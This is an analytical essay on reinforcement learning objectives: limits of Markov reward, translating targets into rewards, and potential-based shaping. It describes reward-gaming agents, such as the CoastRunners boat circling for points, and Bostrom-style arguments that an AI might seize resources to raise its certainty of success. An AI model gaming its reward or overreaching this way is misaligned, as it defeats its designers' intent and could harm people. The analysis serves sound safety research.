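In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey through reward, setting aside its use as a training signal to speed up learning. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each kind, they found a task that no Markov reward can express.

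Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and we can turn it into a story about tanks. A robot alternates between two tanks and uses either pump 1 or pump 2 at each. The owner wants each pump to serve exactly one tank, but doesn't mind which. Let V(1,2) be the value of using pump 1 at the first tank and pump 2 at the second, and so on. Each value is a part that depends only on the choice at the first tank plus a part that depends only on the choice at the second, so

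V(1,2) + V(2,1) = V(1,1) + V(2,2).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No rewards or discount factor can achieve this. The same example gives an ordering of policies and an ordering of two-step trajectories for which no Markov reward exists.

This goal violates temporal γ-indifference, a condition in the theorem of Bowling and colleagues. The owner prefers pump 2 at the second tank if pump 1 was used at the first, and pump 1 if pump 2 was used. A more familiar example is a grid world where the state is only the agent's position. No Markov reward there captures the task "always move in the same direction", where any of the four directions will do.

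The result depends partly on what counts as expressing a task. Suppose the owner accepts every policy except using pump 2 at both tanks. No reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse, because the equation above would then make all four equal. But a lower reward for pump 2 makes all three better than the fourth, which may be all the owner needs.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. So the counterexamples aren't rare accidents. But few people have goals that resemble a random set of policies, so we can't infer much from these shares about how often designers would meet the problem.

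Their more practical result is an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The algorithm needs a full model of the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will operate in may be unable to choose a reward that is certain to work.

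### Several objectives, risk and lost options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a task is trivial to express as a reward if it is just one deterministic policy that depends on the present state, since a designer can reward only the actions that agree with the policy. They instead require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones affects what the agent ends up doing. This standard is demanding, and someone who cares only about the best policy can accept their theorems without much worry.

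By this standard, a single reward can replace several objectives only if it is a weighted sum of them. That excludes giving one objective absolute priority, maximising the worst result, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one quantity while keeping another above a limit.

A limit on an average can reverse a preference in a way that violates independence. Suppose a robot must deliver as much water as possible while using at most 1 unit of power on average. Plan A delivers 1 litre for 1 unit of power, and plan B delivers 3 litres for 2 units. Plan B breaks the limit, so plan A is better. Now suppose each plan has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by doing nothing. The mixture with A delivers 0.5 litres on average. The mixture with B delivers 1.5 litres for an average of 1 unit, which is within the limit, so the mixture with B is better. Bowling and colleagues give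 a similar example.

Whether this counts against reward depends on what the owner wants. If 2 units of power would blow a fuse, a coin flip doesn't make plan B acceptable, and a large enough penalty for blowing the fuse expresses the goal well. If the owner is managing an electricity bill, the limit applies to the average, so the reversal makes sense.

Giving one goal absolute priority over another violates continuity instead. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a "safety first" condition, under which any chance of a particular outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. They show that the reward must then be a pair of numbers. The agent compares the first numbers, which concern safety, and uses the second only to break ties. In their example, the best policy gives up a high reward when the other direction is safer, but pursues it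 when both directions are equally risky. A version of the Bellman recursion still holds, with a matrix in place of γ.

The climbers on Mount Everest have a goal of this form. An ordinary reward can often produce the right behaviour in a known environment, as Kolobov and colleagues showed with a large finite penalty, but no fixed penalty expresses the priority in every environment.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose that an agent's utility is the square root of its total reward, and it can take 4 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of 10. An agent that has collected nothing should take the 4, since its expected utility is then 2 instead of about 1.58. An agent that has collected 100 should gamble, since its expected utility is then about 10.24 instead of 10.20. The right choice depends on past rewards, but a Markov reward does not depend on them.

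Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory in the same way, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no Markov reward can produce a return that is the square root or logarithm of another reward's return. Exceptions exist if we count only the trajectories possible in a particular environment, for example when every state has a single path leading to it. Building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward may not work in a different one.

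Skalse and Abate also describe *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which does not require the agent to ever return. In any one environment, a designer can penalise the states from which the agent cannot get back. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment, because the environment's transitions determine which states those are. Such an instruction could be useful for a robot that trains in a simulation, since the robot might then avoid places that are more dangerous in reality than in the simulation.

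### Other ways to express a goal

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas, though they say the word is harsher than they intend. They object that writing down a reward function commits the designer to all five conditions, often without any thought about whether they suit the goal. They question completeness because it requires a comparison between any two experiences, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Against independence, they cite the Allais paradox. In one version, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble that is somewhat better on average, but switch to the gamble when both options carry the same large added chance of winning nothing. *Three Dogmas* recommends using other languages for describing goals alongside reward.

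Hamidi and Deacon (2025) raise a further objection from biology in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They argue that an organism's set points, such as its temperature and acidity, are constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise. They accept that having many drives is not itself a problem, because a fixed function can combine them into one number, as the regulator's cost combined discomfort and effort. Their better argument concerns goals like gathering food while keeping the risk of death below a set limit. The best policy for such a goal may have to be random, such as foraging with a probability of one half, whereas a deterministic policy can always maximise a sum of rewards.

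Their argument against completeness is less convincing. They note that grass and grasshoppers live in different niches and that there is no common scale for judging which is better. That compares organisms, while completeness is about a single agent's preferences.

In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) start from preferences over distributions of experience and do not use reward. They group the distributions that an agent likes equally and call each group a *telic state*, after the Greek word for an end or purpose. A telic state resembles a target set, except that its members are distributions of experience rather than states of the world.

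Suppose an agent has ten pulls to divide between two levers, and the left lever wins 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent. If the agent wants an expected total of five wins, pulling each lever half the time puts it in the right telic state. An agent rewarded for each win would always pull the left lever and expect eight wins. In general, with any fixed reward for pulls and wins, the expected total reward changes linearly with how often the agent pulls the left lever, so no such reward can make an even split the uniquely best policy.

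Amir and colleagues give a learning rule that moves a policy towards a chosen telic state. They also inferred the goals of rats from choices between wells that differed in the size and delay of a drink. The inferred goals gave more weight to large and early drinks than goals fitted to random choices did. But they scored each history by a weighted average of counts, which average reward could also express, so the experiment doesn't show that describing rats' goals requires the richer language. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues further for this approach, partly on the ground that intrinsic drives fit poorly with an externally supplied reward.

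Richer languages also have gaps. *Linear temporal logic* can state goals about the order of events, such as "eventually fill the tank, and never let it run dry afterwards". It can express some policy orderings that Markov rewards cannot, but for deterministic policies in a deterministic environment it only separates successes from failures. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* points out that it therefore can't rank three such policies from best to worst. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen goal languages and list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. Average reward still can't express everything a Markov reward can, because one-off events don't affect it.

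### Putting the past into the state

Many of the counterexamples disappear if the state includes more of the past. For the robot with two pumps, the state only needs to include which pump it used last. A reward of 1 each time it switches pumps then makes it use one pump at the first tank and the other at the second, as the owner wanted. Recording the direction of the last move solves the grid-world task, and recording the total reward so far lets an agent with a square-root utility decide when to gamble. Bowling and colleagues endorse this solution for goals that violate only temporal γ-indifference.

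The extra memory makes learning harder. Recording a choice between two pumps only doubles the number of states, but recording the last ten choices among three actions multiplies it by 59,049. Abel and colleagues kept to Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. The agent also needs access to the record. If only the designer has it, the agent will get different rewards for the same action in situations it can't tell apart.

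Memory doesn't help with every counterexample. It can't make justice and mercy comparable, or represent an infinitely bad outcome with a finite reward. A limit on average power use depends on what would have happened in other runs, and a record of the present run doesn't contain that information. To reward an agent for staying able to return to the start, the designer still has to know which states it can return from.

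The reply also weakens the reward hypothesis. If the designer can add anything to the state, including the full history, then a reward exists for every goal that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Almost any behaviour then maximises some reward, much as it maximises some utility function over histories. We therefore have to know what an agent's state contains to learn anything about the agent from the fact that it maximises a sum of rewards.

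## Translating between target states and rewards

Learning algorithms usually need a reward function, so a designer with a target state in mind must turn it into rewards. The obvious ways of doing this can lead to different behaviour. A designer can also turn a discounted sum of rewards into the chance of reaching a target state, though the target is then artificial.

### From a target to a reward

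Let T be the step on which the agent first enters the target set G. One translation is an *arrival reward*, where the agent receives 1 at step T and the task then ends. Another is a *step cost*, where it receives −1 at every step until it arrives, and the task then ends. A third is an *occupancy reward*, where it receives 1 for every step that ends in G, and the task continues forever.

Suppose a robot has three ways to fill an empty tank. A fast pump fills it in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise burns out, leaving the tank empty for good. A slow pump always fills it on the third step. A high-pressure hose always fills it in one step but cracks it, so the water drains on the next step and the tank never holds water again. If either pump succeeds, the tank stays full. The expected returns are:

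| Reward | Discount factor | Fast pump | Slow pump | Hose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrival reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Step cost | 1 | −∞ | −3 | −1 |
| Step cost | 0.9 | −1.9 | −2.71 | −1 |
| Occupancy reward | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 1 |

Without discounting, the expected arrival reward is the probability of ever reaching G, so it reproduces the achievement goal exactly. The slow pump and the hose are equally good. The undiscounted step cost instead gives a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the hose is best and the fast pump has an infinite expected cost because it can lead to a dead end.

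With discounting, the arrival reward and the step cost rank the three options in the same order. This holds in general. The arrival reward gives a return of γ^(T−1), and the step cost gives

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −1/(1 − γ) + [γ/(1 − γ)] × γ^(T−1).

The step-cost return is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the arrival return. In this example, it is −10 plus 9 times the arrival return. With discounting, the same policy is therefore best under either reward, though the choice between them, which designers sometimes debate, may affect how fast an agent learns.

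Discounting, however, changes the goal. At γ = 0.9, the arrival reward favours the fast pump over the slow one, even though the slow pump is certain to succeed. Raising γ above about 0.95 reverses the ranking. But for any γ below 1, a slow enough route is worth less than a quick gamble, even if the route is sure to succeed. At γ = 0.99, a route that always arrives on the twelfth step is worth about 0.895, slightly less than the fast pump.

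The occupancy reward, which is closer to a maintenance goal, makes the hose the worst option because the tank is full for only one step. The two kinds of goal may even have the same reward function. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025) use a reward of 1 whenever the next state is in the goal set, and specify separately which states end the task. A maze task ends when the agent reaches the goal, while pole balancing continues because the pole has to stay balanced until time runs out.

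A goal made of several facts is harder to translate. Rani and colleagues translate a planning goal by adding an "exit" action that ends the task, with a fixed reward for each goal fact that holds when the agent exits. This works for a single fact, but if the goal has two facts and one already holds, the agent can exit at once for half of the full reward. At γ = 0.9, it prefers to do so whenever achieving the other fact takes seven steps or more, because 2 × 0.9⁷ is less than 1. The designer can avoid this by giving a reward only when all the facts hold, but the reward is then no longer a sum of separate scores for each fact.

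### Rewarding time at the target

*Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains a single policy to reach many different targets, with the current target g as one of its inputs. In one version, from Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, the reward for taking action a in state s is

(1 − γ)γ × P(next state = g | s, a).

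This looks like a reward for getting to g. But if s₁, s₂ and so on are the states after each step, the expected return is

(1 − γ) × [γP(s₁ = g) + γ²P(s₂ = g) + γ³P(s₃ = g) + …].

Every step at g adds to the sum, so this is an occupancy reward, and the factor 1 − γ only changes its scale. At γ = 0.99, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues used in most of their experiments, an agent that reaches g on step 100 and stays there has a return of about 0.37. An agent that reaches g on the same step, leaves after one step and never returns has a return of about 0.0037, a hundredth as much.

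Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents on simulated tasks, such as walking to a point or pushing an object into place. The agents often failed to stay at the goal. A larger neural network increased the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal at least once, but on seven tasks even the best agent spent less than half of the episode there. A simulated humanoid flung itself at the goal and fell over, although the optimal policy was to run there and stay. The researchers infer that the agent was not optimising its objective effectively. Someone who watched only the humanoid might reasonably have guessed that it was rewarded for arriving.

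Target states have a large advantage for learning because an agent can use runs that miss the goal. An untrained agent rarely reaches its goal, so nearly all of its rewards are zero. *Hindsight experience replay* replaces the intended goal with a state that the agent reached later in the same run, so a failure at one task becomes a successful example of another. These examples can be useless. When a robot arm had to push a puck to a new position, the untrained arm usually missed the puck, so the replacement goal was often where the puck already was.

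Engineers can also break a distant target into a series of nearer ones. This can fail if an intermediate goal specifies, say, a robot's position but not its speed, because the robot may then arrive too fast to make the next turn. Serris and colleagues addressed this by showing the agent its next two goals and rewarding it for reaching each one. In most of their navigation and pole-balancing tests, this agent learned more stably and from less experience than the alternatives.

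### From a reward to a target

The weights in the goal-conditioned return can also describe a random stopping time. If a process stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, the chance that it lasts exactly k steps is (1 − γ)γᵏ. Bortkiewicz and colleagues note that the return is therefore the probability that the agent is at g when the process stops, apart from a constant for the starting state. The same idea lets us turn any bounded, discounted reward into the probability of reaching a target.

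First, we rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the range. This multiplies every return by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. (If the task can end, the end must count as an absorbing state whose reward we rescale too. Otherwise the added constant would change how much the agent gains from a longer episode.)

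Next, we add two absorbing states to the world, "success" and "failure". After each step, the process stops with probability 1 − γ. If it stops after a step with reward r, it enters "success" with probability r and "failure" with probability 1 − r. If it doesn't stop, it continues as in the original world.

The process is still running when reward rₜ arrives with probability γᵗ, whatever the agent does. It then stops with probability 1 − γ and, if it stops, succeeds with probability rₜ. Adding up over all steps gives

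P(success) = (1 − γ)E[r₀] + γ(1 − γ)E[r₁] + γ²(1 − γ)E[r₂] + …
= (1 − γ) × expected return.

A policy that maximises the probability of success therefore also maximises the expected return, and vice versa. For the original tank robot at γ = 0.9, the values of 10 for a full tank and about 9.89 for an empty one become success probabilities of 1 and about 0.989. With an empty tank, there is a chance of about 1.1 per cent that the process stops before the robot fills it.

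For a fixed episode of N steps without discounting, we can instead pick one step at random and use its reward as the probability of success. The overall probability of success is then the expected total reward divided by N.

This translation is mathematically exact, but its target is a state we added to the model, not a condition of the tank, and entering it depends partly on luck. For example, the robot could sell its pump for 5, or keep it and earn 1 per step after filling the tank. If we scale the rewards to between 0 and 1, selling the pump gives a 10 per cent chance of reaching the target state and keeping it gives 18 per cent. Keeping the pump is the best choice, but a robot that does so still fails to reach the target state 82 per cent of the time.

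The target could not instead be a set of the tank's own states. Starting from an empty tank, a robot that always tops up and one that always rests when the tank is full will both eventually fill it with probability 1. They are equally likely to reach any set of tank states, but always topping up has the higher return. Requiring the tank to stay full forever after it is first filled would distinguish these two robots, but it would not distinguish a robot that rests at every step from one that rests once in a thousand steps, because both have zero probability of meeting the requirement.

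The stopping chance is artificial too. At γ = 0.9, the imagined process lasts ten steps on average, while the real robot may run for years. The robot has no reason to change its behaviour over those years, because the chance of stopping at the next step stays the same however long the process has run.

An agent with this artificial target also behaves differently from one with an ordinary achievement goal. A robot that only has to fill the tank once is finished when the tank is full, but a robot that aims at "success" has to keep the tank full at every step, because the process might stop at any step and the robot can't make it stop sooner. We therefore can't apply predictions about ordinary target-state agents, such as that they finish, to every reward maximiser just because each has a target of this kind.

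### When progress earns a reward

An arrival reward may describe a task accurately and still be hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that designers often use trial and error to find a replacement that gives more frequent feedback. Adding rewards to guide learning is called *reward shaping*. A common form rewards progress towards the target.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When the agent received rewards for moving closer, it learned to circle the goal and never arrived. To see why, suppose a rider earns 1 for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal from 10 metres away earns 10 in total, but riding from 10 metres to 8 and back earns 2 each time, and the rider can repeat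 this forever.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

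DeepMind (2020) later described the boat's points as a shaping reward. But the points came with the game, and OpenAI used them as the main reward rather than adding them as guidance to a correct objective. Both cases still arose because the reward function let the agent gain reward by following a loop back to where it started.

The agent doesn't need a loop if it can earn a reward by waiting. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this in a world with three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0. The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1 and is useful only because it leads to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. ("Terminal" here means valued for its own sake.) From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can return to the instrumental goal. The agent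 can also choose to stay at the instrumental goal.

Suppose M = 100 and a full round takes 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps moving earns 99 per round, or 0.99 per step. Suppose the designer then mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 instead of −1, because reaching it is a good sign. Under this reward, moving through the cycle earns 105 per round, or 1.05 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the true reward, it earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this world.

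A more systematic form of this mistake is to mix a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward the agent can expect from there. With the numbers above, a mixture of about 98 per cent reward and 2 per cent value is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share of value in the mixture, the best policy for the mixed reward has the worst possible average true reward if M is large enough and the terminal goal is hard enough to revisit. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding things people value will only encourage an agent to do the task as a person would.

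Rewards learned from human choices can contain the same mistake. A standard method shows people pairs of short trajectories and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If neither trajectory reaches the treasure, this assumption implies that people have no preference, but most would choose the one that gets closer. The learning algorithm then assigns reward to being close. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare only single steps and judge them by both present reward and future value, the learned reward converges to the value function plus a constant.

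They also point to an earlier experiment on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. One remedy is to model human choices as depending on both reward and value, and to learn the two separately. But a small error in separating them could still matter in a world like the three-state one.

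It is an open question how common such worlds are. The first theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that learned rewards in practice will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The danger requires both a highly rewarding state that the agent can't revisit often and a useful but unrewarding state that it can revisit often. Achievement goals are the most extreme case of the first condition, because success ends the task and any further reward.

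### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s) for every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With discounting, the extra rewards over the first three steps add up to

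[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The extra rewards therefore add −Φ(s₀) to the return whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies from a given starting state stays the same.

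If a task ends, the potential of its end state should be zero. Otherwise the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent may end the task at a particular time or place just to increase that term.

In the bicycle example, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of minus the distance to the goal, a rider who goes from 10 metres away to 8 and back in two steps gets extra rewards of 2.8 and then −1, which total 1.9 after discounting. A rider who stands still at 10 metres gets 1 at each step, which also totals 1.9 after discounting. Over the whole future, both get a discounted total of 10 in extra reward, and so does a rider who goes straight to the goal. Their total rewards differ only in the reward for arriving, so the best policy is to ride to the goal.

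The remedy also works for states with high value. In the three-state world, the agent got stuck because it received a reward for every step it spent at the instrumental goal. If that state instead had a potential of 10, the agent would gain extra reward when it arrived but lose some for each step it stayed, because staying would add 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step.

Any bounded potential preserves the best policy, even if it rewards the agent for moving away from the goal, though a bad potential may slow learning. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't get them but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. So the potential changes the agent's starting guesses about how to reach its goal, but not the goal itself.

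Ng and colleagues also show that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying by a positive constant may make a worse policy optimal. A designer who knows the environment well can safely use other bonuses. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

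The guarantee covers only the best policy. An agent that is still learning may behave quite differently with and without the extra rewards. The extra rewards also preserve whatever goal the original reward expresses, so if OpenAI had added a potential to the CoastRunners score, the best policy would still have been to collect as many points as possible.

### Which form people find easier to write

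Rani and colleagues tested whether people without training in AI find targets easier to specify than rewards. Each of the 15 participants worked on three tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. Participants watched a video of the machine's behaviour, then described its objective once as a list of facts to achieve and once as a table of scores for taking certain actions when certain facts held.

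Only 18 per cent of the 45 goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the 45 reward functions. The most common mistake in the goals was to include facts that were true only partway through the video. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot put it down at the end. That makes the goal impossible for a planner to achieve, because the fact can't be true along with the rest of the final state. In a table of rewards, a score for holding the suitcase can give credit for an intermediate step.

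The scoring was somewhat more lenient for rewards than for goals. Rani and colleagues counted a reward function as correct if it led to the behaviour in the video, even if it also allowed other equally good behaviour, but they counted a goal with missing facts as wrong. Excluding the four reward functions that allowed other behaviour would reduce the success rate for rewards to 38 per cent, which is still about twice the rate for goals.

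The gap disappeared in two follow-up tests:

| Test | Participants and tasks | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 people, three tasks each | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that become false | 5 people, three tasks each | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, without actions | 15 people, one task each | 67% | 67% |

The first follow-up suggests that many of the original errors came from misunderstanding what a final-state goal is, and that a clearer display can prevent them. There were only five participants, so the difference between 73 and 67 per cent is a single answer out of 15. Rani and colleagues conclude from the second follow-up that including actions helps people write rewards. That inference is weak, because the share of correct rewards was higher without actions than in the original test, although the follow-up used only the suitcase task.

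People preferred goals even when they made more mistakes with them. In the original test, they took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward function. They also rated goals as less mentally demanding, and 87 per cent found them easier to specify. Another 15 people tried to predict behaviour from an objective by choosing among three videos. They were right 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with rewards, and most also found goals easier.

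Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The samples were small, each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and the result of every action was certain. The agents also couldn't get stuck in loops, which probably made the reward functions look better than they otherwise would have. A score for an intermediate step is most dangerous when the agent can collect it repeatedly, as in the bicycle and boat examples.

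## What an agent does after reaching its goal

Until the tank is full, the robot's two possible goals lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the achievement goal takes the form of an arrival reward with γ = 0.9, so the robot receives 1 when it first fills the tank and nothing afterwards. From an empty tank, the value A of this goal satisfies

A = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × A,

because an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise the robot tries again one step later. This gives A = 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. A full tank is worth 10 to the reward-sum robot instead of 1, so its value from an empty tank is 9/0.91, the 9.89 found earlier.

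Multiplying the second value by 1 − γ gives the first, because the robot can keep a full tank full with certainty and its return therefore depends only on when it first fills the tank. If every available pump left the robots with a tank they could keep full, both robots would rank the pumps in the same order, and we couldn't tell the robots apart by watching them fill the tank.

They differ once the tank is full:

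| Goal | Value of topping up | Value of resting |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank once (already done) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for every full step | 10 | about 9.89 |

The reward-sum robot tops up the tank at every step, forever. The achievement robot is indifferent between keeping the water and letting it drain, so any penalty for topping up, even 0.01, makes it rest. The reward-sum robot keeps topping up as long as the penalty for each top-up is less than 0.1, which is the chance of losing the water during a step of rest (assuming that filling has no penalty).

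Without such a cost, the robot's behaviour depends on details of its program that have nothing to do with its goal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines a goal-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 when it achieves its goal, which it can do at most once. The weight of this utility halves with each step of delay. When several actions are equally good, the agent takes the one that comes first alphabetically. After success every action is worth zero, so the agent would repeat the alphabetically first action forever, whether that action is harmless, such as "rest", or harmful, such as "drain the tank".

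What the robot does after its first success also depends on its memory. If its policy depends only on whether the tank is full, it will fill a tank emptied by a leak just as it filled the tank the first time, because the two look the same to it. If it also rests whenever the tank is full, it will behave like the maintenance robot that waits for an error. Training that rewards only the first success could therefore produce a robot that keeps refilling the tank for years.

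Designers usually avoid the problem by specifying what happens after the agent reaches its goal. They can end the task, instruct the agent to stand idle, or give it another goal. When the agent has a sequence of goals, Serris and colleagues note that reaching an intermediate one should not end the task.

### Doubt about success

So far the robot has been certain that the tank is full. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that uncertainty can keep an agent working even if its goal is modest. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group, summarises his example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by trying to become surer that there are ten than by stopping. Bostrom uses the term *infrastructure profusion* for the danger that an AI will turn most of the available resources into infrastructure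 for its goal, at people's expense.

Nate Soares makes a similar argument in a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that looks for actions with a high expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra buckets can't raise the score above 1. But if the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, and it has resources to spare, it will always look for ways to raise that probability. The cauldron might have a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

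Eliezer Yudkowsky tells the same story in MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He argues that a score that can only be 1 or 0 does not imply a finite amount of effort, because the probability of success never quite reaches 1. A robot with galactic-scale technology might pour enormous volumes of water onto the cauldron to make success very slightly more likely.

We can test the argument with numbers. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability of 0.01 that it has failed. Each check finds and repairs half of the remaining failures, at a cost of 0.0001 on the same scale as the score:

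| Check | Gain in the probability of success | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0025 | yes |
| 3 | 0.00125 | yes |
| 4 | 0.000625 | yes |
| 5 | 0.000313 | yes |
| 6 | 0.000156 | yes |
| 7 | 0.000078 | no |

The robot stops after six checks, with a remaining doubt of one in 6,400. If checks carry no penalty, every one is worth making and the robot never stops.

Even a tiny penalty for each check is enough to stop this robot fairly soon. If the penalty is 100,000 times smaller, the robot makes 23 checks instead of six. How soon it stops also depends on how quickly the checks reduce its doubt. If the doubt after n checks were 0.01/(n + 1), the robot would make nine checks at the original penalty and 3,161 at the smaller one. Bostrom's conclusion therefore requires both uncertainty and a penalty for effort that is zero, or so small compared with the value of the goal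 that the agent uses a dangerous amount of resources before it stops.

Soares's broom meets this condition because its score contains no costs, which he lists as a separate defect. Mickey's own score would subtract 10 for a flooded workshop and 1,000,000 if someone died. If the broom's score included everything Mickey cares about, the broom would stop pouring long before it flooded anything. Soares worries that when an agent pushes this hard on its objective, even a small omission can have large consequences.

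### Ways to make the agent stop

The calculation suggests giving the agent a penalty for effort. An agent with several goals already has one, since resources it uses for one goal aren't available for the others. But this penalty shrinks as the agent nears certainty that it has reached all its goals, so having more goals may only delay the problem.

The goal itself can also give an agent a reason to stop checking. Suppose every check has a one in 10,000 chance of permanently tipping over the cauldron. The broom then stops after six checks, even if its effort carries no penalty. In practice, too, interfering with finished work often risks spoiling it. This is less reassuring for more capable agents, which could find safer ways to check.

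*Superintelligence 12* notes that an agent has less reason to invest in long-term infrastructure if its goal takes few resources to fulfil or its time horizon is short. One commenter suggested a fixed energy allowance for everything the AI controls. This would limit the damage, but an agent with an allowance and no penalty for using energy would still have a reason to use all of it. Another suggestion was to let the AI stop once it is sufficiently certain, such as 95 per cent, that it has reached its goal. This is a form of satisficing and has its own difficulties.

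A third commenter proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips, then do nothing, and not prevent the world from going on as usual. The commenter argued that an AI that couldn't understand the added part couldn't understand "make ten paperclips" either. That may be right, but someone still has to write the added part into the goal. While discussing a suspend button in his talk, Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had a utility function for "do nothing".

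After a fixed deadline passes, the agent has no reason to keep checking whether it succeeded. Under these goals, certainty has no value of its own, so a check is only useful if the agent can still correct a failure. If the robot's goal is for the tank to be full at noon, nothing it does after noon can make a difference. If it is instead told to fill the tank as soon as possible, it would fill the tank quickly but might then go on checking, since a late repair is better than none. Discounting doesn't remove this reason to check, because it shrinks the value of a late repair without ever making it zero.

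A deadline leaves the agent free to use extreme means before time runs out, so a safer goal would be limited in both scale and time. Even then, a very capable agent might do a lot of damage in an hour. A recurring goal, such as "full at noon every day", gives the robot some reason for restraint, because extreme measures today could wear out the pump or lead people to interfere tomorrow. But it also gives the robot a lasting reason to stay in operation.

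### What happens after a deadline

A deadline also removes the agent's incentive to consider what its actions cause afterwards. Reinforcement learning researchers often meet this problem because they tend to train agents in episodes of fixed length. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two uses of a time limit. The limit can be part of the task, as in a ten-minute game, or only a convenience in training, where frequent restarts give the agent more varied experience of a task that has no natural end.

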